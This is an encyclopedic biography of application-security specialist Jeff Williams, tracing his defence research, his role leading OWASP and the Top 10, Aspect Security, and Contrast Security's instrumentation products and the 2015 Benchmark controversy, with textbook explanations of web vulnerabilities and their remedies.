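# Jeff Williams, application security specialist: OWASP, Aspect Security and Contrast Security

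## Early career and Aspect Security

Jeff Williams is an American specialist in application security, which involves finding, fixing and preventing weaknesses in software rather than in the network around it. For most of its first decade, he chaired the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP; the W stood for "Web" until 2023), a volunteer community backed by a non-profit foundation. He led the drafting of the first OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications. He co-founded Aspect Security, a consultancy, and Contrast Security, which sells software that monitors other programs from the inside. His RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jeff Williams*, calls him a pioneer of the field.

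Most of the detail about Williams's early career comes from Williams himself. The fullest account is his profile on OWASP's old wiki, *User:Jeff Williams* (Williams, 2015), which includes a long interview passage. Documents from the 1990s confirm some of what he says and fill one gap, but his word is the main evidence for several episodes.

### What firewalls missed

A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world. The basic kind decides what to let through by port, a number on each connection that indicates which program should receive it. Dyck (2002), in *Web Application Security Woes*, explained why this was no longer enough. The design assumed one application per port, so that closing a port cut off the application behind it. Once companies moved their business onto the web, most application traffic travelled through ports 80 and 443, which carry web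 pages and which a company with a public website has to leave open.

Suppose an online shop shows a customer an invoice at a web address ending in 1001, and the customer changes the number to 1002. The firewall lets the request through because it is an ordinary request for a web page, on a port the shop has opened on purpose. Encryption does not help, because the server decrypts the request and processes it like any other. If the shop's own program does not check that the invoice belongs to the person logged in, the customer can read a stranger's invoice. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not intend. In *Web Security*, a set of lecture slides for Boston University, Egele concluded that an organisation's application code is part of its security perimeter.

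Microsoft, in *Web Application Security Fundamentals*, described "we have a firewall" as a common misconception about security, but acknowledged that some firewalls also examine the content of traffic. Those firewalls can stop attacks that contain a recognisable pattern, but the invoice request contains none, because 1002 is a valid number when the right customer sends it.

### From user interfaces to secure systems

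Williams earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive psychology and computer science from the University of Virginia, with a specialisation in AI. He then took a master's in human factors engineering, the study of how to fit machines to the people who use them, at George Mason University, whose *MA in Psychology* page gives the year as 1993. He later earned a law degree from Georgetown, focusing on cyberlaw and intellectual property. Conference biographies have sometimes slightly overstated his education. For example, QCon's *Jeff Williams, Aspect Security*, from 2007, credits him with an advanced degree in computer science, which by his own list he studied only as an undergraduate.

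Williams had meant to design user interfaces, and says he got into security by accident. In 1992 he was working at TRW, a defence contractor, on the interface for a large Navy system. The system had to meet class B2, the third-highest of seven in the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for deciding how far to trust a computer with classified information. Williams took on a research project to move the interface to a compartmented mode workstation, a machine that lets one person work with material of different classifications while keeping each kind separate. He liked the problem of securing something so complex, and stayed with it.

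### Rewriting Java programs as they load

Of Williams's early projects, his research on Java security mattered most for his later work. Java 1.0 appeared in 1996, and part of its appeal was that a browser could download a small Java program and run it at once. To make this safe, Java confined such programs to a "sandbox", a set of restrictions on what they could access. With funding from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Naval Research Laboratory, Williams looked for a second line of defence in case an attack got around the sandbox.

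He describes his solution as a special class loader that modified bytecode to wrap security-relevant calls with a reference monitor.

1. A Java program reaches the computer as bytecode, compact instructions for the Java virtual machine, which executes them. The original source code need not come with it.
2. The virtual machine does not take in the whole program at once. A component known as the class loader fetches each piece (a class) when the program first needs it. Java lets developers substitute a class loader of their own, and Williams did so.
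3. His loader searched the incoming bytecode for calls to methods that matter for security. Deleting a file or opening a network connection would be typical examples.
4. Around each such call it inserted extra instructions leading to a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses every sensitive operation according to a policy.
5. The virtual machine then ran the altered class. At the point where the original program would have deleted the file, the monitor ran first and could stop the deletion.

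The great advantage of this method is that it requires neither the program's source code nor its author's cooperation. The check also runs where the dangerous operation happens, so it can observe the program's real behaviour, which a network filter has to infer from a request. The weakness is in the third step, because a loader of this kind protects only the calls on its list. An attacker who finds another way to achieve the same effect, for instance through code written in a language other than Java, bypasses the monitor. Contrast Security's products use the same basic technique of adding code to a program to monitor it from within.

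After this Williams spent several years on a network guard, a device that controls what passes between networks of different classification. It handled web traffic, file transfers and database queries, and Williams calls it "a very early application firewall". Its operators defined exactly which data formats and messages were acceptable, and it refused everything else, whereas most later products of that type look for known attacks and block them. If a field should hold a six-digit part number, for example, only six digits get through, which stops new attacks as well as known ones. This approach is laborious because somebody has to write the rules for every application and revise them whenever the application changes.

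### Rating the people who build secure systems

In the same decade Williams helped to write a capability maturity model, a scale for judging how well an organisation carries out its work, to help buyers tell whether a supplier was good at security. Its second version is the SSE-CMM Project's *Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model SSE-CMM Model Description Document* (1999). The project's members complained that secure products either went through a long and expensive evaluation, and often reached the market after the need for them had passed, or had no evaluation, so the buyer had to take the seller's word. Rating the organisation offered an alternative, because the rating would still hold when the product changed.

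The model splits the work into 22 process areas. Eleven concern security directly, such as assessing threats or vulnerabilities, and the rest cover managing projects and running the organisation. Appraisers place each area on one of five levels. At level 1 people do the work informally, at level 2 they plan and track it, at level 3 they follow a well-defined process, at level 4 they control it with measurements, and at level 5 they improve it continuously. A firm can therefore be at level 3 for assessing vulnerabilities and at level 1 for another area.

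The National Security Agency started the project in April 1993, and representatives of more than 60 organisations endorsed the idea at a workshop in January 1995. The first version of the model followed in October 1996. Between June 1996 and June 1997 the project tried the model out on two large system integration efforts, two service providers and a product developer. Five appraisals are enough to find out whether people can use a model, but far too few to establish that organisations with higher ratings build safer systems.

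Williams says that he chaired the group that wrote the model, and that it later became the international standard ISO 21827. The acknowledgments in the SSE-CMM Project's *Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model* (1997) list him as a current member of the Author Group but do not identify the chair. They also list him at Arca Systems, a security consultancy, along with Dave Wichers, with whom he founded Aspect five years later.

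### The assurance argument

One of the eleven security areas in the model is called "Build Assurance Argument", a subject Williams had been publishing on for some time. An assurance argument is a structured case that a system's defences meet the threats it is likely to face. In *Pretty good assurance*, a 1995 workshop paper, Williams, Schaefer and Landoll asked developers to state their claims about a system's security clearly and to provide evidence that clearly explains why anyone should believe them.

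Williams and Douglas Landoll, a colleague at Arca, divided such an argument into five elements, which *Enterprise Information Assurance Framework* lists as need, claims, evidence, reasoning and an assumption zone. Applied to the online shop and its invoices, they might look like this:

- The assurance need is the degree of confidence the owner requires. The shop holds names and home addresses, so it wants good grounds for confidence, though not the proof that a weapons system would call for.
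- The claim is that no customer can read another customer's invoice.
- The evidence consists of a design document in which every invoice request passes through one function, a reviewer's finding that this function compares the invoice's owner with the person logged in, and a test in which one account asked for 500 invoices belonging to other people and received none.
- The reasoning ties these together. If every request goes through the function, and the function turns strangers away, then no request can return a stranger's invoice. The test is there in case the reviewer made a mistake.
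- The assumption zone is where the evidence runs out. The shop assumes that the login page has identified the customer correctly, and that nobody can read the database directly.

The assumption zone is arguably the most useful of these. A thief with a stolen password can read the victim's invoices while all the evidence remains true, but an owner who has read the assumption at least knows where to look next.

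The framework also sorts claims into four types, which are correctness, effectiveness, usability and workmanship. *Assurance* (Abrams, Landoll and Stoneburner, 1998) summarised this scheme from a 1995 Arca document by Williams and Landoll. Correctness means that the system matches its specification, while effectiveness means that the chosen defences suit the threats. The shop's ownership check could be entirely correct but still ineffective if stolen passwords are the real danger. Evidence for each type can come from the technology, the process that produced it, the people involved or the environment they worked in, which gives sixteen combinations to cover.

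Abrams and colleagues pointed out that the grid does not indicate which source of assurance is best, and that one customer may rely on analysis of the technology while another prefers to know who built it. Two careful readers could therefore come away from the same argument with quite different levels of confidence. The method makes their disagreement easier to locate but does not settle it. Williams thought the method had lasting value, and later wrote that he was glad to see application security specialists starting to use assurance arguments.

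### Exodus and the founding of Aspect

Williams does not mention Arca in his own account, which goes from the maturity model straight to Exodus Communications, a company that hosted other firms' websites. Exodus bought Arca's consulting business from Arca's parent company, CyberGuard, on 2 October 1998, paying about $3.4 million in cash, according to the contract in Law Insider's *Asset Purchase Agreement* (1998). InternetNews' *CyberGuard Sells Arca to Exodus* gives the same figure. Tech Monitor reported that Exodus wanted to build more security into its hosting service. Williams was technical director of the Exodus Global Security Practice by the end of 1998, so he presumably joined Exodus through the purchase.

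By his account, a customer then led Williams to work on application security. A Fortune 10 company wanted Exodus to host its software, but required a review of every line of code before it went on the internet. Unlike configuring a firewall, this meant reading the program itself and following what happens to a request after it arrives. In the online shop's case, a reviewer would notice that the code never checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer. Williams set up a practice that assessed applications, trained developers and advised on security requirements and design.

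In April 2002 he left to do only this work, founding Aspect Security with Wichers, Noelle Hardy and others. The firm's office was in Columbia, Maryland, one of the four places where Arca had operated. According to GovernmentBidders' *Contractor Directory*, Aspect sold services for securing custom web applications at any stage of their life, as well as security certification and engineering for government. It also ran training courses, for which it built WebGoat, a practice application that it later gave to OWASP.

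Aspect was mainly a consulting business, but it also had a product, PointGuard, a device that controlled web browsing, database access and file transfers between government networks. Williams's guard had handled the same three kinds of traffic in the 1990s, and PointGuard was very likely that guard or a descendant of it. The title of one paper Williams wrote during his Aspect years calls security code review, a service the firm sold, "the Best Way to Eliminate Vulnerabilities in Software".

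Williams was still Aspect's chief executive in 2007, according to QCon. By October 2015 he was describing himself as chief technology officer of Contrast Security. On 10 January 2018, the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY, 2018) announced that "the team from Aspect Security" had joined its cybersecurity practice in the United States. It named John Pavone as Aspect's former chief executive and did not mention Williams.

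Later biographies describe this as a sale. SC Media's *Jeff Williams*, for example, calls Aspect a company "acquired by Ernst & Young". EY itself described a team joining, gave no price or terms, and did not say whether it had bought the company, bought some of its assets or only hired its staff.

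## The OWASP Top 10 and his years as OWASP chair

### An answer to the SANS Top 20

In the early 2000s Williams was trying to interest government agencies in application security. The agencies agreed that it was a problem but, as Williams tells it, said they were "managing to the SANS Top 20", a list of serious internet vulnerabilities from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Williams decided that his own field needed a top ten, and a small team at Aspect led the drafting of one for OWASP.

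Williams drafted the list quickly. In Infosec Institute's *Transform your organization with a Security Champion*, an interview from some fifteen years later, he said that he wrote down his own top ten, argued about them with colleagues at work for a few days and published the result. He and his colleagues had spent three or four years reviewing applications for large companies, and the list reflected their impression of what mattered.

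Williams sent the press release to a web security mailing list on 12 January 2003, the night before its publication. Mark Curphey, who had started OWASP, was still its chair. In the release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) complained that organisations spent heavily on network security "and somehow forget about the applications". Steve Christey, who edited a public catalogue of vulnerabilities at the research organisation MITRE, hoped that customers would use the list to hold software vendors to a minimum standard. By September, Curphey (2003) could report many thousands of downloads and a recommendation from the US Federal Trade Commission in *OWASP Survey 2003*.

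### The ten categories of 2003

InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities* described all ten:

1. **Unvalidated parameters.** The application uses information from a web request without checking it.
2. **Broken access control.** The application does not enforce limits on what a logged-in user may do. The online shop that let a customer read a stranger's invoice had this flaw.
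3. **Broken account and session management.** Poor protection of passwords, or of the tokens that keep users logged in, lets an attacker take over someone's identity.
4. **Cross-site scripting (XSS).** An attacker uses the application to deliver an attack to another user's browser.
5. **Buffer overflows.** Input that a component fails to check crashes it, or gives an attacker control of it.
6. **Command injection.** The application passes an attacker's input to another system, which executes part of it as a command.
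7. **Error handling problems.** An attacker provokes errors that reveal details of the system or crash the server.
8. **Insecure use of cryptography.** Developers build encryption into the application badly, so it protects little.
9. **Remote administration flaws.** Administrators run the site through a web interface that outsiders can also reach.
10. **Server misconfiguration.** The server runs with unsafe settings, often those it came with.

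Command injection includes attacks on databases, as Dyck (2003), in *Top 10 Web App Vulnerabilities*, explained. Most applications query their databases in a language called SQL. OWASP (2013) gives the example of an application that builds its query by joining fixed text to a customer number from the web address:

```
"SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID='" + id + "'"
```

If the number is 1001, the database receives a request for the account whose `custID` is `'1001'`. But an attacker can replace the number with `' or '1'='1`, and then the database receives this:

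```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID='' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the space meant for the customer number, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The command now selects accounts where the customer number is blank or where 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, the database returns every account.

The usual remedy is a parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder for the customer number, and supplies the number separately. The database then treats whatever the attacker types as a customer number and finds no match. According to OWASP, reviewers can easily spot the flaw by reading the code, but testers often have trouble finding it from outside.

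### From opinion to data

Williams called the first list "just anecdotal" in *Adding "A7"* (2017). OWASP made minor updates in 2004 and 2007, and in 2010 began to rank the entries by risk instead of by prevalence alone. For the 2013 edition, seven security firms, including Aspect, supplied eight datasets covering more than 500,000 vulnerabilities in thousands of applications. The ranking combined these figures with agreed estimates of how easy each type of flaw was to exploit and detect, and how much harm it would do.

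Figures like these partly reflect where testers look. Broken authentication rose a place in 2013, and OWASP thought the likely cause was closer scrutiny, not a real increase. The project also let experts add dangers they thought developers were neglecting, such as cross-site request forgery, which entered the list in 2007. In this attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in victim's browser send a request the victim never intended.

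The list is now in its eighth edition, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026). OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. Contributors reported how many applications they had tested and how many contained a given weakness at least once. An application with 4,000 instances therefore counts the same as one with four, which matters because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once. OWASP averaged scores from public vulnerability records to rate the severity of each weakness.

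Eight of the ten categories come from the data. OWASP lets practitioners choose the other two in a survey, because it can take years before anyone can test for a new weakness at scale.

| Current category | Nearest category in 2003 |
|---|---|
| 1. Broken access control | Broken access control (2nd) |
| 2. Security misconfiguration | Server misconfiguration (10th) |
| 3. Software supply chain failures | None |
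| 4. Cryptographic failures | Insecure use of cryptography (8th) |
| 5. Injection | Command injection (6th) and XSS (4th) |
| 6. Insecure design | None |
| 7. Authentication failures | Account and session management (3rd) |
| 8. Software or data integrity failures | None |
| 9. Security logging and alerting failures | None |
| 10. Mishandling of exceptional conditions | Error handling problems (7th) |

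OWASP presents the last category as new, though error handling was on the original list. Williams had expected developers to get the first ten problems under control so that OWASP could move on to harder ones. He told Infosec Institute that the lack of progress was "a failure of OWASP".

That may be too harsh. A top ten always has ten entries, so a category can stay on it even as the flaws become rarer. Request forgery fell from fifth to eighth in 2013, and OWASP said it had become rarer because organisations and web framework developers had paid attention to it for six years.

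Williams no longer runs the Top 10 project. He is not among the current edition's five lead authors, although Contrast Security contributed data. In 2013, OWASP still thanked Aspect for "initiating, leading, and updating" the list since 2003, and *Top 10 2013 Introduction* (Williams and Wichers, 2013) names the two men as the list's primary authors. The biographies that say he created the Top 10 are broadly right, although colleagues argued over it with him.

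### Founder and chair

The claim that Williams founded OWASP needs more qualification. Curphey announced the project on 24 September 2001 in an email that OWASP reproduces on its history page. The official launch followed on 25 November, in Curphey (2001), *Announcement : The Open Web Application Security Project*. On OWASP's podcast, Curphey named David Endler among the people who worked on it at the start, and said that Williams and Wichers "were not there in the immediate phase". This is compatible with Williams's own account that he first heard of OWASP in 2001 from the author Chuck Pfleeger.

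Biographies nevertheless call him a founder, including the one in OWASP's 2026 conference programme. This is true of the OWASP Foundation, the non-profit behind the project. Curphey (2004), in *OWASP Updates*, credited the foundation's creation to "Jeff's work". OWASP dates the incorporation to 21 April 2004, and its *Finance & governance* (2026) lists a Delaware certificate from that year.

Sources differ on when Williams became chair. Curphey was chair in January 2003, and in May 2004 he wrote that Williams had taken over "a while back". Williams says he took over in 2003. OWASP (2011) dates his term from 2004 to 2011, perhaps counting from the incorporation.

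His departure is easier to trace. His board seat came up for election in 2011 under a reform described in OWASP's *Summit 2011 Revised Election Process* (2011), and he was not among the candidates. The agenda in OWASP's *September 6, 2011* (2011) still has "Jeff" giving the chairman's report. OWASP's *September 20, 2011* (2011) lists six people, not including him, who were to divide up the board's roles for 2012. The board picked Michael Coates as the next chair at a conference that month, according to the OWASP blog page that carries Alamri's *OWASP AppSec USA 2011* (2011). The newly elected members' terms began on 1 January 2012.

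Williams was therefore chair from some point in 2003 or early 2004 until late 2011. His SANS Institute biography gives the length as eight years, which is about right. His 2017 company biography gives nine, which requires rounding up, and a figure of ten years would be too high.

### Running OWASP

Williams described OWASP when he took over as "just a domain name and a few small projects". In May 2004 it was without its servers because its hosting company had failed to pay a bill and the network provider Cogent had taken the machines. Curphey appealed for spare hardware and said the new foundation meant donors could now deduct it from their taxes. Williams had also set up a management structure, and the foundation had a board of advisers that included Pfleeger and people from Wall Street banks.

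Williams wrote the rules for OWASP's conferences and local chapters to keep vendors from using the events to market products. OWASP also began to pursue companies that advertised "OWASP Compliance" or said their products addressed the Top 10. Consultancies such as Aspect could still benefit, because they sell expertise and could gain from a good talk that didn't mention a product. Williams acknowledged that OWASP gave Aspect a chance to demonstrate its skills, and that many customers had contacted the firm after seeing its work there.

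His other major change was the move to a wiki in 2006, which let anyone with an account write and edit OWASP's material. Some of the early content was poor, and Curphey had wanted a stricter publishing process instead. He later admitted that he had been wrong, said it was the wiki "that really made it take off", and credited "Jeff or Dave". Williams reported fewer than ten cases of abuse in the first year and dozens of contributions a day.

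By the end of his time as chair, OWASP had 1,670 members eligible to vote. Its 2011 American conference took more than $250,000 in registrations and $130,600 from 24 sponsors, according to Alamri.

### Free tools and standards

Williams and his colleagues also built several of OWASP's best-known projects. One was WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable practice application from Aspect's training courses. A learner reads a lesson on database injection, for example, then carries out the attack on a practice page. Bruce Mayhew led the project for years, and volunteers still maintain it.

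The XSS Prevention Cheat Sheet covers a single type of attack. Suppose someone submits a customer review containing a script to the online shop. If the shop inserts the review into its page unchanged, every visitor's browser will run the script as though the shop had written it. In 2003, Dyck recommended converting angle brackets, which mark the start and end of a script, into harmless codes that the browser displays as text. The cheat sheet goes further and gives a separate rule for each place the text might appear, because other characters are dangerous inside a web address or JavaScript. Jim Manico, who worked at Aspect for a time, also wrote parts of the cheat sheet, which remains in OWASP's series.

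The Enterprise Security API (ESAPI) is a library that supplies defences like these as functions. Programmers can call one tested function to clean up their output instead of writing their own. Williams started it because he thought organisations should standardise their defences. But a flaw in the library affects every application that uses it until that application's developer installs the corrected version. ESAPI still has maintainers, but they advise people starting new software to consider alternatives first.

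The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) lists what a secure application has to do, in requirements that a reviewer can check one by one, whereas the Top 10 names broad dangers. It has three levels, so a bank can demand more than a small shop. Williams wrote the first version with Wichers and Mike Boberski of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Other volunteers later took it over and released version 5.0 in May 2025.

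### Scoring a risk

Williams also lists the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology among his works. It helps an organisation decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The user scores eight factors for likelihood from 0 to 9 and averages them, then does the same for impact. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

The shop whose customers can read each other's invoices might score the likelihood like this:

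| Likelihood factor | The shop's situation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | Customers who are good with computers | 5 |
| Motive | Some possible reward | 4 |
| Opportunity | An ordinary customer account is enough | 7 |
| Size of the group | All registered customers | 6 |
| Ease of discovery | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Easy | 5 |
| Awareness of the flaw | Obvious | 6 |
| Detection | The shop keeps logs but nobody reads them | 8 |

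The eight scores add up to 48, so they average 6.0, the lowest average that counts as high. For the impact on the business, the shop might score financial damage 3, damage to its reputation 5, breach of regulations 5 and loss of privacy 7. These average 5.0, a medium impact. In the method's table, a high likelihood and a medium impact make a high overall risk.

A small change can alter the rating. If an employee starts reading the logs, the score for detection might drop from 8 to 3, lowering the likelihood to 5.4 and the overall risk to medium, although the flaw is still there.

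Organisations that cannot judge the effect on their business can use a separate set of technical impact scores. The shop might give 6 for lost confidentiality, 0 for damage to data, 0 for lost service and 1 for lost accountability, since the culprit has to log in. The average of 1.75 is a low impact, which combines with the original likelihood to give a medium risk. These scores are not measurements, and are useful mainly because people have to explain the judgements behind them.

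The Top 10 uses a simpler version of this scheme. In 2013 OWASP rated injection as common, easy to exploit and of average difficulty to detect, with a severe technical impact. It left readers to work out who might attack them and how the damage would affect their business.

### The 2013 complaint

Developers build most modern applications largely from open-source components, pieces of code that anyone may reuse. A flaw in a popular component can therefore expose thousands of applications at once. The 2010 Top 10 mentioned this danger under misconfiguration, and the 2013 edition gave it its own entry, A9.

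The new entry was good news for Sonatype, which ran a major repository of such components and sold tools for managing them. Aspect already had a relationship with the company. Williams and others at Aspect had analysed Sonatype's download data in an earlier study, covered in Help Net Security's *Widespread use of vulnerable open source components*. In May 2013 Sonatype vice president Weeks (2013) welcomed A9 in *OWASP recognizes component security* and quoted Williams on its recommendations: "Sonatype's tools make them much easier."

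An OWASP member criticized the 2013 Top Ten on the OWASP wiki page *Issues Concerning The OWASP Top Ten 2013*, which is marked as one individual's opinion. The member described Aspect's research for Sonatype as paid work and cited complaints that its statistics were unscientific and biased. According to the page, the quotation had not gone through OWASP's quote approval process, which Williams had championed on the board. The member also complained that A9 did not mention free tools that did a similar job, and that Aspect had hosted a chapter meeting to promote Sonatype. Meetup's listing for a talk on A9, *What's Hiding in Your Software Components* (2013), confirms that the speaker was Sonatype's chief security officer.

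OWASP's *June 10, 2013* (2013) lists alleged ethics violations over the Top 10 on the board's agenda. The project fixed one problem on the member's list. Two of the data suppliers had required readers to register before seeing their statistics, and OWASP obtained public links after another member, Christian Heinrich, objected (OWASP, 2013).

Williams responded to the accusation in 2017, when a dispute over that year's draft revived it. He called it "misguided" to suspect any motive other than concern for security. He wrote that Aspect benefited when people learned more about application security, but so did everyone else, and that the firm gained far more from older entries such as SQL injection and access control.

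That is a reasonable defence of Aspect's motives, and the entry has held up well. Under different lead authors, OWASP has widened it into a category for supply chain failures and moved it up to third place, with overwhelming support in the practitioners' survey. The endorsement is harder to defend, because Williams was a primary author of a list that was supposed to be vendor-neutral, and he recommended the tools of a company his firm had worked with.

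OWASP members had already worried that one firm could have too much influence. At their 2011 summit, when Williams and Wichers held two of the six board seats, someone suggested limiting each company to one seat. A former board member argued in Leanpub's *OWASP Organization* that OWASP had outgrown its structure, and that this structure could produce biased results "even when there is no malice". When the complaint reached the board in June 2013, Wichers was in the middle of a two-year term.

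## Contrast Security and the disputes over vendor influence

### From Aspect to Contrast

Contrast started as an Aspect Security plug-in that monitored a company's applications from the inside and reported their vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Contrast security plugin invisibly monitors applications during testing* covered the launch, when the basic edition was free and the paid ones started at $199 per application per month. Williams, still Aspect's chief executive, said that security technology had to be simple enough for anyone to use and had to work "across an entire application portfolio". A consultancy has trouble covering a whole portfolio because its experts can review only a limited number of applications in a year.

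Williams and his Aspect colleague Arshan Dabirsiaghi then turned the product into a separate company. MDBizNews, a business news service run by the State of Maryland, calls it a spin-off of Williams's consulting firm. Technical.ly and citybizlist date the founding to 2013, but SiliconANGLE (2021) and a company press release (Contrast Security, 2016) give 2014. The company's own date is probably safer.

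Williams became chief technology officer. Bruce Fram was the first chief executive, Alan Naumann replaced him in February 2016, and Rick Fitz has since taken over. Aspect carried on separately until its team joined EY. EY's announcement was vague, but Wichers says in *User:Wichers* that EY acquired the firm in 2017. He co-founded Aspect and went on to work for EY, so his account makes a sale more likely.

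Contrast raised $16 million in 2016, $30 million in 2017 and $65 million in 2019. In November 2021 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, bringing its total to $269 million, according to SiliconANGLE. Its customers then included BMW, DocuSign and Walgreens. The valuation is five years old and comes from a private funding round, so it is a poor guide to the company's current value.

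The company now focuses mainly on "application detection and response", which means spotting attacks on running applications and alerting the customer's security team. Contrast Security's *Press Releases* lists partnerships with Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog in late 2025. It also reports that the research firm Gartner named Contrast a "Visionary" that year, a label for companies it rates higher for their ideas than for their ability to carry them out. *OWASP Founder Jeff Williams* (Smith, 2026) reports that Williams was still chief technology officer in September 2026. He also sits on the board.

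### Following one request

Contrast's products rely on instrumentation, which adds sensors to a program to report what its code does as it runs. Dabirsiaghi compared this to a doctor using an MRI scan, and older tools to a doctor who only asks questions.

The vulnerable database query from the 2013 Top 10, which joins fixed text to a customer number from the web address, shows how it works:

1. When the application starts, the product adds sensors to its code, much as Williams's Java class loader did in the 1990s. They go where data enters the program, where the program copies or joins text, and where it does something risky such as querying a database.
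2. A tester opens an account page, and the browser sends the customer number 1001. The first sensor marks these four characters as untrusted, because they came from outside and could have been anything.
3. The program joins the number to the fixed text. Another sensor copies the mark to the new, longer piece of text, so the product still knows which four characters came from the user.
4. If the program had passed the number through a function that makes it safe, a sensor there would have recorded this. In this case the program does no such thing.
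5. The program sends the command to the database. The last sensor finds untrusted characters inside the command and reports a vulnerability, along with the line of code and the request that led to it.

The number 1001 is harmless, but `' or '1'='1` could take the same route and would return every account. People who know nothing about security can therefore uncover the flaw through ordinary testing, without attacking anything. If the developer switches to a parameterised query, the customer number is sent separately from the command, and the last sensor reports nothing.

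### What other tools would find

Static analysis (SAST) searches a program's code without running it. If a program reads a customer number and later builds a database command, a static tool checks whether the number can reach the command. This is easy when both steps are on one line. In a large application, the number may pass through dozens of functions, and the tool has to account for paths that the program might never take. If one of those functions always replaces the number with a fixed value, a tool that misses this will raise a false alarm.

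Dynamic scanning (DAST) tests a running application from outside. A scanner would send `' or '1'='1` in place of the customer number and check the response. A database error or a page full of other people's accounts would reveal the flaw. But if the application returns the same "thank you" whatever happens, the scanner has little evidence to use, and even when it finds the flaw it cannot identify the faulty line of code.

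Static analysis and dynamic scanning also have advantages over instrumentation. Veracode, a security company that sold several kinds of testing and resold Contrast's product, pointed out that static analysis does not need a working system with test data, so developers can use it earlier. Dynamic scanning does not require changes to the server.

### Finding flaws and blocking attacks

Contrast sells instrumentation for two purposes. Interactive application security testing (IAST) finds vulnerabilities while someone uses the application, and runtime application self-protection (RASP) detects and blocks attacks from inside it. Contrast began with IAST and added RASP in June 2015, Parkerson (2015) reported in *Contrast Security Release New Enterprise Application Security Platform*. It later sold them as Contrast Assess and Contrast Protect.

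In the example, IAST reports the flaw when the tester sends 1001, while RASP lets the request through because nobody is attacking. When an attacker sends `' or '1'='1`, RASP detects that the input has changed the meaning of the command and blocks the command before it reaches the database. The flaw is still in the code, but the developers have more time to fix it.

RASP also has more information than a firewall. A firewall that rejected every apostrophe would block a customer named O'Brien. RASP works inside the application, so it can detect whether the apostrophe ends up in a command or is handled safely as data. False alarms are still more serious in RASP than in IAST, because they can block a paying customer, whereas in testing they waste a developer's time.

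### Where instrumentation falls short

The sensors can only analyze code that runs, so if nobody opens the refund page during testing, IAST will not find flaws in that page's code. Veracode used 65% as an example of how much of an application testers might cover in practice.

The vendor also has to build sensors for each programming language. In 2015 Veracode considered IAST a poor fit for applications in JavaScript, PHP and older business languages such as COBOL, and for mobile apps. It also said IAST missed some kinds of vulnerability, including hard-coded passwords.

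The missing ownership check in the online shop is also hard to find this way. The shop may handle the changed invoice number with a safe parameterised query, and following the number through the code does not show that the invoice belongs to someone else. This gap is serious because broken access control is first in the current Top 10.

Finally, the sensors add some load, because their instructions run along with the application's own. A slight delay hardly matters in testing, but RASP runs while customers use the application.

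### The 92% score

Contrast became a premier corporate member of OWASP in January 2015. In its announcement, OWASP (2015) said that it did not endorse commercial products, but introduced the company as "creator of the world's fastest application security software". Corporate members provided a third of OWASP's funding.

In April OWASP released the Benchmark, a free collection of small test programs for measuring how well security tools find vulnerabilities. Wichers, who had founded Aspect with Williams, led the project. The US Department of Homeland Security began funding it in August.

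On 23 September, Contrast Security published its own results in *Cyber Security Benchmark Highlights Legacy Product Failures* (2015), giving itself a score of 92%. The best free and commercial static tools each scored 33%. The best free dynamic scanner scored 18% and the best commercial one 17%. The subheading mentioned the government funding, and the release quoted a Homeland Security official, although he praised only the Benchmark.

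The scoring is simple. Some of the test programs contain a real vulnerability, and others only appear to. A tool's score is the percentage of real vulnerabilities it reports minus the percentage of false ones it reports. Suppose there are 100 of each:

| Tool's behaviour | Real flaws reported | False flaws reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
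| Finds most flaws, with many false alarms | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Finds few flaws, with no false alarms | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Finds nearly all, with few false alarms | 98 | 5 | 93 |

Random guessing therefore scores zero. OWASP confusingly called the result an accuracy score, and Contrast wrote of products that were "33% accurate". Most readers would think the tools were wrong two times out of three. If half the test cases contain real vulnerabilities, a tool that scores 33 has judged about 67% of the cases correctly, and one that scores 92 has judged 96% correctly. The gap is still wide, but smaller than in the advertised figures.

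Veracode objected to combining the two percentages at all. The third and fourth tools in the table have the same score, but a bank that fears missing a flaw would prefer the third, and a small team with no time for false alarms might choose the fourth.

Veracode's more damaging criticism was that the Benchmark came with a script that filled in every form in the test application. IAST tools could therefore observe all the code running, which rarely happens in practice. Veracode proposed multiplying the IAST tools' scores by the share of code that testers normally reach. At 65%, Contrast's score of 92 would fall to about 60, still well above 33.

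The choice of test cases also mattered. In many of them, the program receives unsafe input but replaces it with a fixed value before it reaches the database. OWASP counted any warning about these cases as a false alarm. This scoring suits a tool that monitors the program as it runs, but it is reasonable because nobody can exploit these cases, and an older test suite from the National Security Agency did the same. OWASP offered to adjust the scoring for static tools that could label such warnings separately. It also removed a group of disputed tests after the makers of three rival tools complained.

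OWASP warned that most of the tests were much simpler than real applications. Two versions were also in use, one with about 21,000 tests and a newer one with fewer than 3,000, which OWASP had shortened so that dynamic scanners could handle it. Contrast's release mentioned the larger number but did not state which version each product was tested on. OWASP's project page gave results for five free tools and an average for six unnamed commercial static tools, but no score for any named commercial product.

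Contrast's result is decent evidence that instrumentation follows data well through simple Java programs when every page gets used, but much weaker evidence for the suggestion in the release that customers could replace their static and dynamic tools. Williams made a similar case for the Benchmark in the trade publication Dark Reading, while arguing with Jason Schmitt, who ran the rival Fortify business at HP. Veracode concluded that both vendors had an interest in the outcome.

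### The board steps in

OWASP members complained about the marketing and the project's neutrality. In October, several board members met the project's leaders and vendor representatives and expressed "deep concern". The board discussed the matter at a two-hour meeting in November and made its decisions on 9 December.

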